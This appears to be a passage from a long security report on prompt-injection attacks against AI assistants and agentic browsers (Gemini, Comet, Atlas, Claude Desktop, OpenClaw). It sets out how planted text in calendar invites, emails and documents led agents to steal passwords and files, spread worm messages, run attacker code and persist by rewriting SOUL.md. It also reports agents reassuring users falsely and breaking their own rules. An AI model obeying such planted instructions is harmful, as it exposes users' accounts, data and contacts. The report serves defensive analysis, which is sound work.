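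Video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails and the self-spreading email were rated critical. Phishing and stealing meeting details were rated very high. Abusive speech, controlling the boiler or lights, and finding the user's location were rated high. The remaining four were rated medium or low.

The researchers report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but ten out of 14 is 71%. They may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once for each way of delivering it, which would make 11 out of 15, or 73%.

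A bigger limitation is that none of the six factors measures how often Gemini followed the attacker's instructions. "Very likely" therefore means that the attack needed few resources and was easy to attempt. The 73% is a share of the scenarios the researchers chose to analyse, not an estimate of how many users an attacker would succeed against. The critical rating for email theft reflects what an attacker might take from a mailbox, although the attack demonstrated took only one subject line.

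### Google's changes

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June it had extended user confirmations for Gemini's sensitive actions, including device control and actions that cross from one app to another. It had also tightened its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences stopped them. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had opened windows in a real apartment.

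Nassi and colleagues estimate that good defences would reduce every risk to medium or below. They did not attack Gemini again to find this out. They assumed that an attacker would now need rare skills, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation, which gives

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17.

An average below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If preparation took between a week and a month, the average would be 1.33, and the attacks with a critical impact would return to high risk. The estimate also assumes different defences from those Google described, including a comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside text.

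In January 2026, after these changes, Miggo used a planted invitation to make Gemini copy private meeting details into a new event, which gives some reason for doubt.

### Comet, local files and a password vault

Gemini needed a separate agent for each service it controlled. An agentic browser is a web browser with an assistant that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, and it only needs the user to be logged in already. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading what the user has open on another. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, agentic browsers break this policy by design, because one assistant works across all the tabs.

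On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, its name for a family of attacks on browsers with AI assistants. The name refers to ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command. In PleaseFix, the browser's assistant takes the harmful step instead of the user. The first two attacks targeted Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity.

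Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the first attack. The researchers sent an invitation to what looked like a job interview, with the hostile text so far down the description that few people would scroll to it. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the text directed it to a website the researchers controlled, which gave it further instructions. Comet then looked through folders on the user's computer, opened a file of fake passwords and sent the contents out in a web address. In one run Comet displayed a warning, but only after the data had left, and it gave no warning when it worked in the background.

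Comet could do this because browsers can open files stored on the computer as well as web pages. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* explains that a traditional browser opens such files only when the user tells it to. Comet could open them without being told to if it determined that a task required them.

Zenity calls the attack "zero-click" and says it requires no user interaction, but also says in the same paragraph that the user must ask the agent to perform a task. The attack is grade 3. The user named the exact event that contained the text, so she had a better chance of avoiding it than someone who asks for a summary of her week.

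Another *PerplexedBrowser* article describes the second attack, which reached a password manager. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought 1Password's browser extension to Comet. In the setup Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the user in to 1Password's website. After another planted invitation, Comet opened the vault on that site, revealed a stored password and sent it to the researchers.

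In a more serious version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself and sent out the account's email address and Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires along with the password to sign in on a new device. An attacker with all three could take over the account and everything in it. Meanwhile, Comet told the user that it had dealt with her meeting. A second sign-in factor would have prevented the takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords from the open vault.

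### What Perplexity and 1Password changed

Zenity reported the file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025 and the 1Password attack to both companies on 3 November. Perplexity issued a fix for the file attack on 23 January 2026. The fix blocked Comet's assistant from opening local files, whatever its instructions, but still let users open them. Four days later, Zenity found a way around the block. Perplexity released a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked.

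Zenity Labs praised this approach because the browser's code enforces the limit, so it does not depend on the model's judgment. But the limit did not cover every way of reaching a file, and Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later summary of the research, reports that the team got past it a second time.

Perplexity's other main limit lets users and companies block the assistant from websites they choose. Blocking 1Password this way would have prevented the second attack. Perplexity also improved its detection of planted instructions and made Comet ask for confirmation more often. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the block on local files is on by default, but users have to list the forbidden sites themselves.

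1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, argue that the assistant only did what a signed-in user could do, and that nobody had broken the company's encryption or sign-in process. They also point out that a locked extension gives an assistant nothing to use, and that the extension has no command to export a whole vault. The lack of an export command offers limited protection, because an attacker who takes over the account can sign in and read the vault without the extension.

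On 30 January 2026, 1Password added an option to turn off automatic sign-in to its website. Users can also make the extension ask before it fills in a password. Zenity Labs writes that the two settings together would have stopped the attack, but that 1Password left automatic sign-in and the long unlock period on by default.

### Other browsers, and actions that reach other people

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on five agentic browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome. In one, the user asked Atlas to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A stranger's comment under the post led Atlas to a hostile page, and Atlas then opened WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all her contacts. The victims include people who have never used an AI assistant, and checking the sender doesn't help them because the message comes from a friend's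 real account.

In another demonstration, Atlas filled the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, but purchases were also possible through Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, so Atlas instructed Rufus to place the order.

The attack on Claude in Chrome began with an email and a request to summarise recent messages. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could copy the user's inbox, share every file in their Google Drive with another account, and take over their Slack and X accounts. According to Zenity, the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

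Zenity had reported the Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026, and the Atlas findings in January. Anthropic classed the reports it received as "informative". In August, SecurityWeek described both sets of flaws as unpatched. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* adds that some of the five vendors issued fixes, while others argued that the browsers were working as intended. That argument is narrowly accurate, because the products are meant to read pages and act on them, but it leaves the user with the risk.

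Zenity sells security for AI agents and has an interest in alarming results, but academic work has produced similar findings. Researchers at the University of Washington got one website to steal information from another through Atlas, and found conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer.

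### A believable email with nothing hidden

The attacks on Gemini and the agentic browsers all used text written to steer an AI, some of it invisible to the user. Varonis tested messages that looked like ordinary work. Its *Phishing for Lobsters* (9 June 2026) describes four simulations with a test agent on OpenClaw, including one in which the agent sent passwords to someone posing as a team lead.

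The agent had two parts. One received each email and planned a response, and the other carried out the plan using a web browser, the computer's command line and Google's office services. Varonis ran the simulations with two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and with two profiles, or sets of written instructions. The generic profile covered only productivity, while the strict profile also warned about phishing and told the agent to verify senders before acting on their requests.

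| Email | Generic profile | Strict profile |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent request for system passwords | Sent them | Sent them |
| Routine request for a customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| Gift card offer with a link to a fake site | Opened the site and entered invented details, then recognised the fraud | Blocked it |
| Request to sign in to a malicious timesheet app | Stopped before granting access | Stopped before granting access |

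The customer list went to someone who claimed to be working from home on a presentation and locked out of the customer database. The list held 247 invented business customers, with contact details, contract dates and about $1.28 million in monthly revenue. The passwords were invented too, but were the kind that would open a company's cloud account, databases and servers.

The agent handled technical deception much better. The timesheet app used Google's genuine sign-in page to request access to the account. The agent worked out where the page would send it afterwards, visited that address, judged it suspicious and stopped. It also consistently recognised messages that imitated Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the gift card case, it withheld real passwords even under the generic profile, but visiting the fake site exposed its network address and let the site send it more text.

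GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than Gemini to enter information on outside sites, but both models fell for the two requests from supposed colleagues.

Varonis writes that the added safety rules "measurably reduced compromise rates", but it doesn't publish the rates or the number of runs. The rules changed the result in only one of the four simulations, the gift card offer. In the password test, the agent afterwards wrote in its record of its reasoning that it had broken the rule.

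This appears to be a grade 1 attack. The agent responded to mail as it arrived, so its owner did not have to ask it anything. The setup was also unusually exposed, because the emails were addressed to the agent, whose job was to deal with such requests. An assistant that only summarises its owner's mail would probably have listed the request for her to answer.

### Why such a request is hard to filter

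Prompt injection filters look for signs of an attempt to take control of a model, such as invisible characters or commands addressed to an AI. The request for the customer list had no such signs. If a real colleague had sent the same words, the agent would have been right to answer. A filter that examines only the wording cannot tell the two emails apart, and one strict enough to block both would stop the agent from doing its job.

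The difference lies in facts outside the message: who owns the sending address, whether that person is allowed to have the list, and whether they usually ask for it this way. In the password test, the false team lead wrote from an outside Gmail account, so ordinary software could have checked the address against the staff directory and blocked the reply. That check would not have helped if an attacker had broken into the team lead's real account.

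A developer can teach a model to treat email as information and never as instructions, but this does not solve the problem when the owner wants the agent to act on colleagues' emails. Varonis acknowledges that information and instructions overlap, since a polite request for passwords is still a kind of instruction. Software fixes are easier for attacks such as Imperva's, in which OpenClaw put text from a contact card in the wrong part of the prompt.

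Varonis also argues that agents are worse than people at this kind of judgment because they do not know how their colleagues normally behave. That is plausible, but the company did not test employees with the same emails, and people also fall for requests from impostors posing as colleagues.

The Hacker News reports that the Dutch data protection authority has told users and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data.

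### Messages that make an assistant pass them on

Once an assistant can write emails, an attacker can send it a message with instructions to copy that message into the emails it sends. If a recipient has a similar assistant, the message can spread again in the same way, as a computer worm does.

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built a worm in a laboratory that spread between AI email assistants. They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains how it worked. An email assistant stored the hostile message with the rest of the user's mail and later retrieved it while preparing another email. The model followed the instructions in the message, copied them into the new email and added private information from the user's other messages. The recipient's assistant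 then stored the new email, which could repeat the process there.

The attack required the user's assistant to store, retrieve and use incoming mail automatically, but it did not require her to open an attachment or follow a link. It would be grade 2 if she had asked for help with an unrelated email, and grade 1 if the assistant answered mail by itself.

In an updated version of the study, the researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five of the emails that an affected assistant wrote went on to compromise another assistant. Whether a worm would spread at that rate depends on how many emails the assistant sends and how many recipients have a vulnerable assistant of their own. A simple estimate is

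new victims = emails sent × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × success rate.

If an assistant emails a worm to ten people who all have vulnerable assistants, and each copy has a 20% chance of succeeding, it causes an average of two new infections (10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2) and the worm spreads. If only one recipient in ten has a vulnerable assistant, the average falls to 0.2 and the worm dies out. The same message could therefore spread quickly inside a company where everyone uses the same product but fail on the open internet. Requiring users to approve each email would also slow the worm, provided they read the whole draft.

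*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack with Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also copied planted instructions into outgoing email, GPT-4o mini much more often.

In ZombieAgent, the researchers' server, not ChatGPT, sent the emails, and Nassi and colleagues had proposed the same arrangement for Gemini. Shutting down the attacker's server would stop this kind of worm, whereas Morris II needed no server to spread.

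More recent experiments use agents that communicate with one another. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that spreads through shared channels and persists by changing an agent's files, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies how worms spread between different agent platforms in controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that Morris II showed an email worm to be feasible, but that the research did not observe one spreading uncontrolled through public email systems.

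## From a message to code running on the user's computer

A hijacked browser agent can misuse any account its user has open. Some assistants can also run programs on the user's computer. An attacker can exploit this for remote code execution (RCE), which means running a program of their choice on someone else's machine. That program can copy documents, look for saved passwords and keep running after the user closes the assistant. Imperva used contact cards to achieve RCE on the user's computer through OpenClaw. In Cato's attack on Copilot's code sandbox, the code ran on Microsoft's servers instead.

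### A calendar and a command line in one assistant

Claude Desktop is the version of Anthropic's assistant that people install on their own computers. Users can add Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026, compares them to browser extensions, except that they run directly on the computer with the user's rights, while Chrome confines its extensions to the browser.

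LayerX, a browser security company, gave Claude one connector that let it read Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that let it run commands on the computer. An event in the calendar contained instructions to download and run a program. When the researchers asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them, Claude ran the program.

Claude took the request as permission to carry out the event's instructions, whereas a human assistant would probably have just resolved the scheduling conflicts. According to LayerX, the event contained no hidden text and no wording designed to manipulate a model. Claude chooses which connectors to use and in what order, and LayerX found no fixed rule that stopped calendar text from reaching the connector that runs commands.

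LayerX's account begins with the event already on the calendar. A stranger would first have to put it there, and whether they could depends on the invitation settings described earlier.

### How well LayerX's claims hold up

LayerX called the attack zero-click and wrote that it required no user interaction, but it started with a user's request. The attack is grade 3, and a weaker case of zero-click than most at that grade, because the user asked Claude to act on her events as well as read them. LayerX reports no test in which the user only asked a question, such as what is on the calendar tomorrow.

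LayerX itself assigned the severity score of 10 out of 10. Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had calculated it using CVSS versions 3.0 and 4.0 (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*). The flaw has no CVE number, according to BeyondMachines' *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerability Exposes Users to Zero-Click RCE*.

Under CVSS version 3, a vulnerability can score 10 only if the scorer marks user interaction as "none". Counting the user's request as interaction would lower the score to 9.6, which is still critical, so the label "zero-click" makes little difference to the score here. If the scorer also decided that the damage stayed within the vulnerable component, the score would be 8.8, or high. CVSS base scores assume that the victim has the vulnerable setup, so a 10 does not show how many people have it.

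LayerX said the attack affected more than 10,000 users across 50 extensions. A user was exposed only if they had both a connector that brought in outside text and one that ran commands. LayerX does not say how many people had both, but the number is probably well below 10,000.

Extensions run with the user's rights, which on many office computers are narrower than an administrator's, so the claim that they have "full system privileges" needs qualifying. Those rights still include access to the user's documents and any passwords the account can read.

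Whether the extensions are sandboxed is also disputed. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, a summary of a news article, reports that their marketing described them as sandboxed. It quotes a critic who concedes that Anthropic may put them in a container, a lighter form of separation, but considers this well short of a real sandbox. Whatever separation existed did not keep the program off the user's computer, where the connector was built to run commands.

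### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Anthropic described the feature as a local development tool and pointed out that users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim must have installed these tools on purpose and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

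According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts. The disagreement was over whether AI companies should ship products with the safe settings already on or let each customer's security chief choose the settings.

Anthropic's best point is that the user had switched off the confirmation prompts. LayerX lists the lack of a confirmation step among the features of the attack but doesn't mention this. A user who had left the prompts on would have had a chance to see the command and refuse it.

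The comparison with third-party software is less convincing. Care when installing software protects people from malicious programs, but neither connector was malicious. The harmful instructions arrived later, in a calendar event, so inspecting the connectors would not have revealed them. The user had also approved each connector separately. LayerX argues that Claude should never pass calendar data to a connector that runs commands unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Permission to run commands without asking is broad, but a user who grants it may be thinking only of her own requests.

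Calling the extensions a development tool also seems odd, because people who have never written a program can easily add them with one click from Anthropic's own marketplace.

LayerX's advice not to use MCP connectors on any system "where security matters" is too broad. Its evidence comes from one pair of connectors in one product, and a calendar connector cannot run a program by itself.

Anthropic had not changed the behaviour when LayerX published its findings. Both companies' public statements date from that week and do not cover later versions of Claude Desktop.

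### Code that ran when an email arrived

The LayerX attack needed a request from the user. *BrokenClaw Part 1* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports the same result in OpenClaw without one. The pseudonymous researcher installed OpenClaw on a new Linux machine with its standard configuration and turned on the Gmail hook, which passes new messages to the agent. When the agent processed an incoming email, a program of the researcher's choice ran and gave the sender control of the machine. Nobody had opened the email or asked the agent anything, so this attack is grade 1.

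The experiment covered six versions of OpenClaw from February 2026 and two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The attack succeeded with both models, although they were very good at recognising planted instructions and refused to run code that looked malicious. The researcher gives no success rate.

Four settings turned a persuaded model into a compromised computer. Only the first required the owner to switch something on.

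| Setting | In February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mail pushed to the agent | With the hook on, new mail went to an agent that could use every available tool | Same, unless the owner sets up a restricted mail reader |
| Sandbox | Off by default | Off by default |
| Rights on the computer | The user's own | The user's own while the sandbox is off |
| Plugins | OpenClaw loaded them automatically from the agent's working folder | The owner must first mark them as trusted |

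OpenClaw had more than three million users in April by its own count, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). This attack could affect only those who had connected the mail hook, which veganmosfet found troublesome to set up.

Plugins are add-on modules that run as part of OpenClaw. GitHub's *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR* (2026), an advisory from 13 March, rates their automatic loading as a high-severity flaw, which OpenClaw's developers fixed in version 2026.3.12. The advisory concerns people who start OpenClaw in a project folder from an untrusted source and does not mention email. But the fix should have blocked the February version of veganmosfet's attack, because that attack also depended on OpenClaw loading an untrusted plugin.

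This flaw, CVE-2026-32920, has a severity score of 8.6 in OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026). The scorers again disagreed about user interaction. The vector in GitHub's advisory lists it as "active", while the vector behind the 8.6, from the security company VulnCheck, lists it as "none".

OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default in September, according to its *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. In the documentation for its June release, OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", though one that limits the damage. veganmosfet at first recommended the sandbox as protection against the email attack, then added in an update that an attacker could defeat it too.

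OpenClaw has changed its advice on email more than it has changed its software. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends sending mail to a separate agent that can summarise messages but cannot use files, commands or the web. The setup wizard does not create this agent, so the owner has to configure it first. Otherwise, OpenClaw warns, the hook runs as the default agent, whose tools the built-in preset does not restrict. An owner who only follows the wizard ends up with much the same arrangement as in February, apart from the plugins.

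OpenClaw's *Security* describes the project's defaults as conservative and says that users who keep them are "in good shape". Its examples mostly concern who can give the agent orders. For instance, a stranger who messages the agent in a chat app usually gets a pairing code instead of an answer. This protection does not help once the mail hook is on, because an email sender needs no pairing code.

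### Six thousand emails that failed

A much larger public test had the opposite result. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some of them sophisticated, and the assistant never revealed the file. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in veganmosfet's experiment.

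If every email had had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of 6,000 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^6000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0005, so the result would suggest a success rate below roughly one in 2,000 if the emails were independent. They were not, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. When the assistant read messages in batches, an obvious attack at the start made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks, and Irarrázaval had to change the setup so that it read each email afresh. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. A real target would get one hostile email among ordinary mail.

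The goals also differed, since Irarrázaval's participants wanted a secret file and veganmosfet wanted to run a program. Irarrázaval had also told his assistant never to reveal passwords, change its own files or run commands because of an email. The assistant could reply but was told not to, so most participants would have learned little from a failed attempt. veganmosfet had a private copy of the software and could see how the model reacted to each draft.

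Irarrázaval's result left him less worried about prompt injection. It is good evidence that most improvised attacks fail against a strong model with clear instructions, but weaker evidence about attackers who can test their attacks beforehand, as Cato's researchers did with Copilot.

### Control that outlasts the message

Once a program has run on a victim's computer, the attacker may want to keep control of the computer. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes how an attacker could do this through the agent itself. In the demonstration, an employee ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 on her work computer and connected it to Slack and her company's Google Workspace. When she gave it a task that involved a document, instructions planted further down in the document made OpenClaw add a chat channel belonging to the attacker.

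OpenClaw accepts instructions through chat, so the attacker could now direct it as the employee did. The researchers had it find files on her computer, send out copies and delete the originals. Zenity Labs calls the attack zero-click. The attack is grade 3 if she had asked OpenClaw about the document, or grade 2 if OpenClaw came across it during other work.

The researchers then made their control of the agent persistent. OpenClaw loads a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity, tone and limits, into every conversation. Through the new channel, the researchers had OpenClaw create a scheduled Windows task that changed this file every two minutes to make the agent collect further instructions from an outside server. Closing the chat channel or restarting the computer did not end the attacker's influence, and if someone had repaired SOUL.md, the task would have changed it again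 within two minutes.

Finally, the researchers used OpenClaw to install a conventional remote-control program, after which they no longer needed the agent. To recover, the employee would have to find the extra channel, the altered file, the scheduled task and the remote-control program. Deleting the document would not remove any of them. ZombieAgent's instructions also persisted, but they were stored in ChatGPT's memory, and clearing that memory would have removed them.

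MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes an experiment in which the security company HiddenLayer achieved a similar result by using a web page to plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw's later prompts. MITRE attributes part of the problem to OpenClaw's memory, which stored web text, the user's commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each one and no expiry date. Text from a stranger's page could therefore still influence the agent weeks later, alongside its owner's notes.

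According to Zenity Labs, the attack needed no software flaw, because every step used a feature as its makers intended. OpenClaw's developers later took a stricter view of steps in which the model changes its own settings. The software had a guard against such changes, but GitHub's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists settings that the guard did not cover, including the sandbox policy, the choice of active plugins and the routing of hooks. An attacker who could steer the model could therefore make lasting changes that weakened the protections around it.

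The developers extended the guard in version 2026.4.20, but the model could still change some sensitive settings. GitHub's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that they had kept a list of forbidden settings by hand and that the list had not kept up as the software grew. In version 2026.4.23, which also contained the fix for Imperva's contact cards, they replaced it with a short list of settings the model may change. OpenClaw now refuses changes to any other setting, including those the developers add later and forget to classify.

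That should stop the model from adding a chat channel through OpenClaw's settings tool. Neither advisory mentions Zenity's research, and neither covers SOUL.md or the computer's scheduled tasks.

### What OpenClaw counts as a flaw

OpenClaw's security policy excludes attacks that consist only of prompt injection. To qualify, a report must show that the attacker got past a boundary, such as the sandbox or the list of permitted users. The policy also excludes reports that depend on write access to the agent's memory files, and it treats running commands as normal behavior for an installed plugin.

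On its trust page, however, OpenClaw warns that emails and documents can hijack the agent, and writes "Nothing is out of scope." Someone who read only that page would expect the developers to treat a hijacking by email as a flaw. The quoted sentence may mean that the security programme covers every part of the project, while the policy sets out which reports the developers will accept as flaws.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, has defended the narrow definition. He writes on the project's blog that OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The developers published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. They closed 95 (87%) of the 109 reports marked critical. He gives "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" as a typical false alarm.

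The numbers show why a small team wants a firm rule. They are less useful for measuring the software's safety because the developers judged the reports under their own policy. The reports they marked invalid could include a correct description of an attack by email.

Steinberger also says that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also shares its access to tools, which he considers part of the design. He makes the same objection to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. According to Steinberger, the researchers had disabled the guardrails and given the agents broad access to the computer.

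The principle works for a chat channel that only the owner can use. It works less well for email, because an agent with a single owner may read messages from hundreds of people. In veganmosfet's experiment, the sender was not on any list of permitted users but still got the agent to act. Even so, veganmosfet agrees that OpenClaw behaved as documented and notes that it warns people before they install it.

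The policy has not prevented useful repairs. The email attack as a whole falls outside the policy's scope, but the developers accepted automatic plugin loading as a high-severity flaw. The second advisory on the settings guard states that the model is not a trusted party in OpenClaw's security design. It is therefore more productive for researchers to report the missing check than the message that exposed it.

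### Who is responsible?

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority formally warned users against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026). It cited major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access to computers, and noted that users give the agent full access to their computer and programs, including email and files. Its advice to keep OpenClaw off systems with sensitive data was sensible that month, when the sandbox was off by default and plugins loaded automatically. Closing the plugin route in March removed one reason for the advice, but the other remains because the sandbox is still off by default.

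Anthropic and OpenClaw both argue that a user who installs a powerful tool and lets it act has accepted what it can do. Paz responded to Anthropic by calling for "shared responsibility", an arrangement that makes clear who must secure each part of an AI tool.

The user can reasonably be held responsible for some of these choices, since she decided to connect Desktop Commander or the Gmail hook, and both products displayed some warning or a permission request. But she cannot see what passes between two connectors while Claude is working, or inspect every email before the hook delivers it. Only the maker can build checks at those points and choose the default settings.

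Anthropic's argument also relies on the user having turned off the approval prompts. In a May 2026 post about its security plans, OpenClaw says the requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, so after a few minutes users let the agent run without asking. If people normally do this, a maker can expect it and has to plan for it. In *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw has since announced an optional mode in which written rules and an automatic review handle low-risk commands, leaving the user fewer to judge.

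## Which permissions separate a nuisance from a takeover

Miggo's attack on Gemini and LayerX's attack on Claude both began with text in a Google Calendar event, and Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* calls the two flaws similar. The attack on Gemini leaked the user's meetings because Gemini had permission to create events, while the attack on Claude ran a program on the user's computer because Claude had permission to run commands.

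### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together put an AI agent at risk of data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry data out. Exposure includes any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model. Willison published this rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* on 16 June 2025, five days after EchoLeak became public.

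A single connector can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes) that outsiders could see. He also lists 14 products and features in which researchers had found this kind of data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But a user who combines connectors from several makers can bring the three parts together herself, and no single vendor can then fix the problem.

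Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than theft. It gives three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

To "change state" means to alter something outside the conversation, such as a file, a calendar or a bank balance. Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

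Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new mail (A), searches the inbox (B) and sends replies (C). Because it does all three, a spam email could make it forward the inbox to an attacker. Its developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could also restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. Most developers would probably restrict C, because an email assistant that cannot see the user's email is of little use, and one that ignores strangers will miss new customers.

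An agent can also switch from one pair of permissions to another during a session. For example, it might browse the open web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent with tools can do worse things. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels every pair of properties "Safe" and only the combination of all three "Danger". In a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can cause harm without access to private data. For example, an agent with only those two properties could delete a public page or publish abuse.

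Meta describes the rule more carefully in its text than in its diagram. The rule is meant to prevent the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and Meta says it does not address lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

Neither rule ranks the possible outcomes. Turning on a lamp and running a program both change state, so both fall under C. To judge how bad an attack could get, a buyer has to look at the permissions in more detail.

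### What each outcome requires

The incidents in the earlier sections fit four conditions. In all four, "untrusted text" means that a stranger's text reaches the model and the model follows the instructions in it.

misleading answer: untrusted text

data theft: untrusted text AND private data AND an open exit

unauthorised action: untrusted text AND permission to change something AND NOT an effective approval step

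code execution: untrusted text AND (a way to run programs OR permission to write where programs load automatically) AND NOT effective isolation AND NOT an effective approval step

The conditions describe what an attacker could achieve, but they don't indicate how often an attack would work. An assistant that meets the condition for code execution may still refuse thousands of hostile emails, as Irarrázaval's did.

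An exit is open if data can pass through it without the user doing anything.

Permission to write where programs load automatically, the alternative in the last condition, is easy to overlook. When OpenClaw still loaded plugins automatically from its agent's working folder, permission to save a file there was in effect permission to run a program, though an owner probably wouldn't have described it that way.

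The word "effective" excludes a confirmation prompt that the user has switched off, and a sandbox that the product offers but leaves disabled.

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, which Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman, Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi published in January 2026, supports this way of ranking attacks. It concludes that the severity of an outcome is "bounded by the capabilities of the compromised application".

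### Why code execution needs no private data

If an assistant can receive messages and run commands, an attacker could take over even a new computer with no documents or saved passwords, and use it to mine cryptocurrency or attack other computers. The trifecta is incomplete in this case because there is no private data to steal. veganmosfet's experiment, on a freshly installed machine, came close to this case.

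On a work computer, an attacker who can run code can usually steal data as well. A program with the user's rights can read her documents and open its own network connections, even if the assistant could do neither. Filtering images in the assistant's answers does not stop it. Data theft alone does not let an attacker run code. EchoLeak, for example, could take a password out of a conversation but could not start a program on the employee's computer. To do that, the attacker would have needed a further step, such as signing in somewhere with the password.

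Meta's rule covers this better than the trifecta does, because property B includes "sensitive systems" and a personal computer reasonably counts as one. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and runs commands on a personal computer has all three properties. On the empty computer, it arguably has only A and C, and Willison says Meta was wrong to call that combination safe.

### The main cases compared

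The next table applies the conditions to attacks from earlier sections. The "missing barrier" is a check that would have stopped the attack as the researchers carried it out, though a determined attacker might have found a way around it.

| Case | Entry point | Grade | Permissions present | Missing barrier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot email summary | Email | 3 | Read the email, write a summary | Reliable detection of planted text | False security alert |
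| EchoLeak | Email | 2 | Read mail, chats and files, display images | Image limits that excluded forwarding services | Data theft |
| ReLeak, sandbox exit | Email | 2 | Read mail, chats and files, run code on Microsoft's servers | A sandbox with no working route to the internet | Data theft |
| GeminiJack | Email, invitation or document | 2 | Search company data, display images | Limits on image addresses | Data theft |
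| ShadowLeak | Email | 3 | Read the mailbox, open web pages | Limits on page addresses | Data theft |
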